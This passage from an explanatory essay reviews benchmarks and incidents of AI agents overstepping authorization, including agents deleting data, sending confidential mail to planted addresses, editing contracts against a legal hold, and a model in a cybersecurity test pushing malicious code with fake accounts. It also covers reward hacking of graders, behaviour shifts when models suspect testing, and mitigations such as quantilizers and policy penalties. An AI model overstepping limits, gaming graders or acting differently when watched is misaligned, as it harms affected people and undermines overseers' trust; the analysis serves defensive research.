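| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
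| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The benchmark's tasks were selected because they led agents to cause harm, so these figures don't mean that coding agents cause harm in most of their work. A language model reworded each request up to five times, until one of four weaker agents finished the task and did damage. This produced 1,046 requests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had done the rewording, also rated the requests for quality, and the benchmark contains the 150 with the highest scores. The results do show that requests found to cause damage with weaker models also cause it with stronger ones, and that a user who checks only whether the task succeeded will miss most of the damage.

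Chen and colleagues did not test a remedy. The newer Claude model did better than the older one, but the two GPT models caused harm at rates too close to tell apart. Qu and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence such as "change no file except the merged one" would help, though nobody has tried it on these tasks.

Unlike the balloon's controller, the agent that emptied the file represented the effect of its action, as shown by its comment in the script explaining that the step prevented repeated appending. But it either didn't consider whether the user wanted to keep the file or guessed wrongly that they didn't.

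### Safe contents, wrong recipient

Office agents show more directly how an agent can recognize one part of what is at stake and miss another. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, tested six models with simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Some agents removed budget figures from an e-mail, which suggests that they recognized the figures as confidential, but still sent the e-mail to people outside the organization or copied in addresses that an attacker had planted.

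An agent can see that a budget figure looks sensitive, but it can't tell from the text alone who may receive it. That depends on facts stored elsewhere, such as a staff list or a confidentiality agreement. An operator could supply those facts by having the agent look up every recipient before it writes. If the only rule is "protect confidential information," the agent has to decide what protection means, and it may decide that deleting a few numbers is enough.

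Li and colleagues also gave the agents ten written rules, including one against leaking confidential information. Detailed instructions for using the apps made agents more capable but also more dangerous. The rules offset some, but not all, of this extra danger in the combinations where the researchers could measure it. With both the rules and the app instructions, the six models still took harmful actions in 7% to 23% of the safety tests on a common framework, OpenClaw.

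One of the safety rules backfired by leading an agent to disregard a genuine limit. In a task about contracts, a legal review said that nobody should amend them until the clients had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, identified this obstacle. It then classified the legal notice as an "embedded override", the kind of planted instruction that its safety rules told it to reject, and changed all five contracts. The same model never made the forbidden changes on OpenClaw. Operators who write rules against planted commands should also say where genuine limits may come from, for example by naming the legal department's folder.

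### Where the pressure comes from

Agents seldom stray into unrelated apps unless something prompts them. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. The agent could use every app, so only the user's request indicated which ones it should change. Reading from an app outside the request didn't count as a violation, but trying to change something in it did, even if the app rejected the change.

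In 0.5% of ordinary runs, on average, agents tried to make a change in an app that the task didn't require. When the researchers planted text suggesting such a change, the rate rose to 24.5%. These attempts tended to reduce the success rates of stronger models more. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, completed 96.6% of ordinary tasks but only 53.2% of those with the planted text.

This contrast helps explain why the rates differ so much between benchmarks. Every task in the authorization benchmark includes pressure, and VeriHarm-Bench includes only requests that have already caused harm. An operator can't use any of these percentages as a forecast. It is more useful to list the pressures a particular agent will meet, such as customers who ask for exceptions or colleagues who suggest extra work, and test the agent with those.

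### A real target during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute uses these conditions to find out what models can do, including how people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

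Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

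AISI's researchers then replayed the exercise in simulation and asked the model about its scope. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. It also continued when the tests flagged that risk, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can correctly state what is at stake and still not act on it.

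Järviniemi and colleagues add a possible explanation. The model frequently concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It may have believed this while attacking, but a simple lack of information doesn't explain its behavior, because it described the harm to real people when asked and argued poorly that they weren't real when that argument permitted an attack. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, though the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

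Anthropic investigated the runs to learn about the model's alignment. In an earlier post, Anthropic had described four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Correcting the false description might have changed the outcome. In AISI's replays, however, the model often attacked even when it could state the important fact itself.

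An agent's answer to a question such as "Would it be wrong to send this?" shows whether it can recognize the harm, but not whether it will hold back. To find that out, an operator has to give the agent the task, the opportunity and a reason to overstep, in a test environment where its actions can't affect anyone.

### Disputes about what the user authorized

Few of these oversteps appear to be matters of opinion. In the authorization benchmark, a person who reviewed 100 runs without seeing the automated verdicts disagreed with three of them. In one, a user had asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer was stricter than the automated judge in this case, finding that the additions exceeded the request, while the judge took them for harmless context. Even if all such disagreements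 were false alarms, an error rate of 3% would lower the overall figure only from 19.2% to about 16%.

The objection applies more strongly to VeriHarm-Bench. Three people reviewed 25 of its tasks and, by majority vote, accepted 84% as realistic requests with a harm the user didn't intend and a test that detects it correctly. Their agreement across these tasks and 25 low-rated ones was only moderate. Even if 16% of all the tasks were invalid and the agents "caused harm" in every one of those, they would still have caused harm in about 50% of the valid tasks, so the main finding would hold.

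If reviewers who study a request carefully can't agree on whether it allows an action, an agent can't reliably infer the answer either. The operator has to settle such cases in advance or make the agent ask.

### Simulated settings and models that suspect a test

All five benchmarks used simulated accounts, files or services, which could distort the rates in either direction. Their designers chose situations that tempt agents to go wrong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary work could produce different rates. But Zhang and colleagues count only the actions on each task's list and stop the agent after 35 turns or about five minutes, and VeriHarm-Bench checks for one harm per task. Neither benchmark would detect damage that builds up over weeks, as damage to a reputation often does.

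Agents also overstep outside simulations. The authorization benchmark started from 44 documented cases, and Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. The AISI incident also involved real people. It remains uncertain how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

A model's behavior in a test is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Outside the test, it might behave better if it attacked because it thought nobody was real, or worse if it behaved well because it thought somebody was grading it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts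 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model can wrongly believe it is in a simulation, as happened in July, and an agent doing real work can make the same mistake through the same faulty reasoning. Good behavior deserves less trust when the model suspects a test, since it may be behaving well because of that suspicion. AISI has since strengthened its sandboxing and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

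## Keeping the agent close to trusted behavior

Geofences, rules and instructions require someone to describe what the agent must not do. An operator can instead start from *trusted behavior*, a known way of acting that people accept as causing little harm, such as how experienced humans do the same job. If the agent departs from it only by a limited amount, even harms that nobody has thought of stay limited. Impact penalties don't require a description of the harm either, but they measure change in the world rather than in behavior.

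### Choosing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent of this kind, the *quantilizer*, in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. If it searches for the most profitable action of all, it may find one that crashes the market. A quantilizer chooses differently:

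1. It starts with the actions that trusted people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take each one.
2. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to score on its task.
3. It keeps the best fraction *q*, such as the best tenth.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the original weights.

If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the trusted people. As *q* approaches 0, it always takes the highest-scoring action that they would ever take.

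Write *D*(*a*) for the probability that the trusted people take action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q* under *D*, so it has to divide each one's weight by *q* to make the new probabilities add up to 1. *Q*(*a*) is therefore *D*(*a*) ÷ *q* for those actions and 0 for the rest. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets something in between.) No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, it follows that:

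Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The expected cost is at most 1/*q* times what it was under trusted behavior. The agent doesn't need to observe the cost or have a variable for it.

Suppose experienced balloon operators cause an expected unseen harm of 0.002 per decision, for instance because one decision in 500 leads to a protest that counts as 1 unit of harm. With *q* at 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most 0.02 per decision, or one protest in 50 decisions. The agent reaches that limit if all the protests come from the top tenth of actions, because it chooses only from that tenth, where the harm averages 0.02. If the protests were spread evenly over all the actions, the agent would cause no more harm than the operators do.

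The bad case is plausible for a balloon because crossing a border often scores well, so an operator should plan for harm near the limit.

The random choice in the last step is essential. *Embedded Agency* compares it to taking an apple from a big heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the heap. Suppose operators use 1,000 routes equally often. An agent that always takes its favorite is 1,000 times as likely to use that route as they are, and that route may cause all of the hidden harm. A 2019 essay, *when to use quantilization*, points out that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions doesn't necessarily solve this, because the agent still tends to settle on one action.

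### How selective the agent should be

A smaller *q* raises the agent's score but loosens the limit on hidden costs. Suppose the operators' actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, their hidden cost is again 0.002, and scores and costs use the same units.

| *q* | Average score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
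| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.020 | 0.930 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.200 | 0.795 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 2.000 | −1.000 |

The guarantee here is best when *q* is about 0.06. If the operators' hidden cost were 0.5 or more, the agent should just imitate them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on hidden benefits being limited. Suppose half of the operators' flights annoy a neighbouring country by 1 unit and the other half earn 1 unit of goodwill, perhaps by bringing internet access after a flood, so the net effect is zero. An agent with *q* at 0.5 might keep only the annoying half and do 1 unit of harm per flight. The bound allows this because the average annoyance has only doubled, but an operator who looked at the net effect would have expected no harm. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation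 has any guarantee.

Carey also tested approximate quantilizers in three simple video-game environments, each with a misleading score. In one, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained on the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the best-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the score-maximizing agent in all three environments, but one of them clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping test. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game where the theory predicted the best results. The pinball game was the only environment where the guarantee applied. These results support using a quantilizer instead of a maximizer, but they are weak evidence that quantilizers improve on imitation.

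### Decisions that add up

The bound applies to a single decision. If the agent chooses each of *n* steps separately, a whole course of action can become up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely as under trusted behavior. For two steps at *q* = 0.1, that is 100 times as likely.

Suppose a balloon makes two flights, each scoring between 0 and 1 as before. The neighbour protests only if both flights come from the top tenth, because together they look like spying. Operators who choose their flights independently make two such flights 1% of the time.

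| How the agent chooses | Average total score | Chance of a protest |
|---|---|---|
| As the operators do | 1.00 | 1% |
| From the best tenth of flights, twice | 1.90 | 100% |
| From the best tenth of two-flight plans | 1.70 | 10% |
| From the best 31.6% of flights, twice | 1.68 | 10% |

Choosing among whole plans restores the tenfold limit. Being less selective at each step would also restore it, but the agent would earn slightly less and, over long sequences, have almost no freedom to choose. With 100 steps, it could reject only the worst 2.3% of actions at each step.

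Separate choices are safer when the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. The agent's total harm is then also at most 1/*q* times the operators' total. If *q* is 0.1 and operators cause 2 units of harm over 1,000 such decisions, the agent causes at most 20. But diplomatic and reputational harm often depends on a pattern of actions.

To choose among whole plans, an operator needs a way to generate them. Suppose a program generates flight plans with the same probabilities as the human operators. The agent could draw 200 plans, rank them and pick one of the top 20 at random. On average, a given plan *a* appears 200 × *D*(*a*) times in the draw, and each copy has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, so the plan becomes at most ten times as likely. But a long plan has to include responses to changing winds, or the balloon can't adapt during the flight.

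### Penalizing departures from a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, let the agent learn freely but penalize it for departing from a *reference policy*, a way of acting that they trust. They assume that the agent's proxy reward has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward in the situations this policy reaches. In other situations, the two can differ without limit. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But an agent that maximizes average speed has its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while everyone else waits.

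The penalty depends on *occupancy*, meaning how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², takes the number of times more likely each state and action is under the agent than under the reference policy, averages it over the agent's own behavior, and subtracts 1. The guarantee is:

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

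Both improvements are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of reward under that policy. The guarantee applies only if the agent never does anything the reference policy never does. The proof uses the difference between the proxy and *r* times the true reward, which has variance 1 − *r*² under the reference policy. A shift in behavior of size χ² can change the average of this difference by at most √(χ²(1 − *r*²)).

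A quantilizer making a single decision is a simple example. Each action it keeps is 1/*q* times as likely as before, so χ² is 1/*q* − 1. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. Choosing from the top half raises the proxy by 0.80 standard deviations, and the subtracted term is 0.6, so the true improvement is at least about 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75, but the subtracted term grows to 1.8, so the agent might do worse than the reference policy.

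Developers of language models usually penalize the *KL divergence* instead, comparing the actions the two policies would choose in each situation. It averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it grows slowly as the ratio rises. An action that becomes 10,000 times as likely contributes about 9 to the KL divergence each time the agent takes it, but 9,999 to χ².

Comparing actions one situation at a time also misses small differences that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step took similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on comparing actions this way can guarantee an improvement. A balloon that chose a slightly more northerly wind every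 hour could reach a border in the same way.

### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tests. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Test | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
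| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The pandemic test is especially relevant to consequences an agent's sensors can't represent, because its proxy reward leaves out the political harm of restrictions. The χ² penalty prevented the disaster that occurred without it, but the agent did only a little better than the reference policy. An agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65, and the penalized agent achieved about 11% of that agent's improvement over the reference policy, compared with 86% in the insulin test. Staying close to trusted behavior can therefore keep a hidden harm from getting much worse without reducing it much.

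As in some tests of impact penalties, the researchers chose each penalty's best weight using a true reward that a real designer couldn't observe.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the original method gave too little training to the neural network that estimates how far the agent's occupancy differs from the reference policy's. As a result, the agent still visited situations that the reference policy never reached, where the guarantee doesn't apply. More training reduced these visits substantially. In the pandemic and insulin tests, the network detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

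They also propose training the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. This gave better worst-case results than the original method. But the worst-case figures exclude any run in which the agent reached a situation the reference policy never reaches, which are the runs where the harm has no limit.

Both methods need a value for *r*, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. Rare harms make the choice harder. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that one trusted decision in a million causes a harm 1,000 times the proxy's standard deviation. The true correlation is then about 0.71, but a log of 10,000 decisions would almost certainly contain no such harm. A designer using that log would estimate a correlation of 1 and, following the formula, set the penalty to zero.

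### Language models and imperfect copies

Language models have a natural reference policy, the model before its latest stage of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a KL penalty toward this earlier model was still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers leave it out.

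One reason to leave out the KL penalty is that it can prevent useful learning. In coding tests for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without the penalty cheated the grading program in 49.8% of cases. A strong penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing the model from changing, and its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before training.

For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing responses is equivalent to comparing occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, so the advantage of penalizing occupancy should matter more for the office and coding agents that overstep their authorization.

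An earlier model is also only a rough copy of the people whose behavior the operator trusts. Suppose experienced operators never send a certain kind of message, but a program trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 0.1%. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 may then send it in 1% of cases, although a quantilizer based on the operators themselves would never send it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses the same problem for KL penalties. A powerful optimizer can exploit strange actions that the imitator is too uncertain to rule out. The paper proposes an imitator that gives low probability to anything the trusted person might never do, and asks for help when it is too uncertain. People may then have to keep answering its questions.

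*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) addresses the case where an operator has several models and believes that some are safe but doesn't know which. Its algorithm draws an output from one model at random, then accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. If two of three models are safe, *s* is 2. The algorithm then never accepts an output that only the unsafe model would produce, and always accepts one that all three are equally likely to produce. After too many rejections, it gives no answer. This protects against one bad model, but not against a mistake that all the models share, such as ignorance of a recent change in the law.

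### When the trusted behavior is safe enough

The limit is a multiple of the harm that trusted behavior would cause in the agent's own setting, which may differ from the harm it caused in the past. A route that caused no complaints last year may cause one now if a neighbour has become more worried about drones. If an agent makes 100 times as many decisions as the operators did, even perfect imitation will cause about 100 times as many protests. The larger scale may also prompt new objections, because a government that ignored an occasional balloon may object to a fleet.

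Past records can give a rough estimate of the harm if somebody checks the places where complaints arrive. If lawyers and diplomats review 3,000 independent past decisions and find that none led to a protest, they can be 95% confident that the rate of protests was below about 1 in 1,000. With *q* at 0.1, the agent's rate would then be below about 1 in 100, provided conditions stay the same. If a harm would be intolerable even once in 100 decisions, the operator needs far more evidence, a larger *q* or a separate restriction.

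The agent also needs a way to draw actions from the trusted source. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for narrow tasks with many recorded decisions, but fair for broad jobs, where nobody has a reliable sample of what careful people would do.

### When the operators know something the agent doesn't

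The derivation of the bound assumes that an action causes the same harm on average whether the operators or the agent chooses it. This assumption fails if the operators avoid harm by using a fact the agent lacks.

Suppose a permit to cross a border is invalid on one day in ten, and crossing without a valid permit does 1 unit of harm. The operators check the permit every morning, cross when it is valid and go around when it isn't, so they do no harm. The agent's inputs don't include the permit, and it learns from the flight records only that operators cross on 90% of days. If it imitates them by crossing on a random 90% of days, it crosses illegally on 9% of all days. If it uses a *q* of 0.5 and crossing scores better, it crosses every day, and illegally on 10% of them. The operators' harm is zero, so a limit of 1/*q* times that harm should have allowed none.

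A penalty on occupancy has the same weakness if its states leave out the permit. The agent can match how often the operators are on each side of the border and still be on the wrong side of it on a given day.

An operator can look for this problem by finding past cases where the agent's inputs would have been nearly the same but people acted differently, and asking those people why. If they cite a fact such as the permit, the best remedy is to add that fact to the agent's inputs.

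When operators know something that is hard to write down, such as a sense that a government is in a touchy mood, the agent can choose from routes they propose. Each morning, an experienced operator who has read the news proposes ten routes they would be willing to fly that day, and the agent takes the one with the best wind. This makes any route at most ten times as likely to be flown as if the operator had picked one of the ten at random, and all ten already take the lapsed permit into account. The method works only if the operator considers each proposal as carefully as a real decision, including the ones the agent is unlikely to choose.
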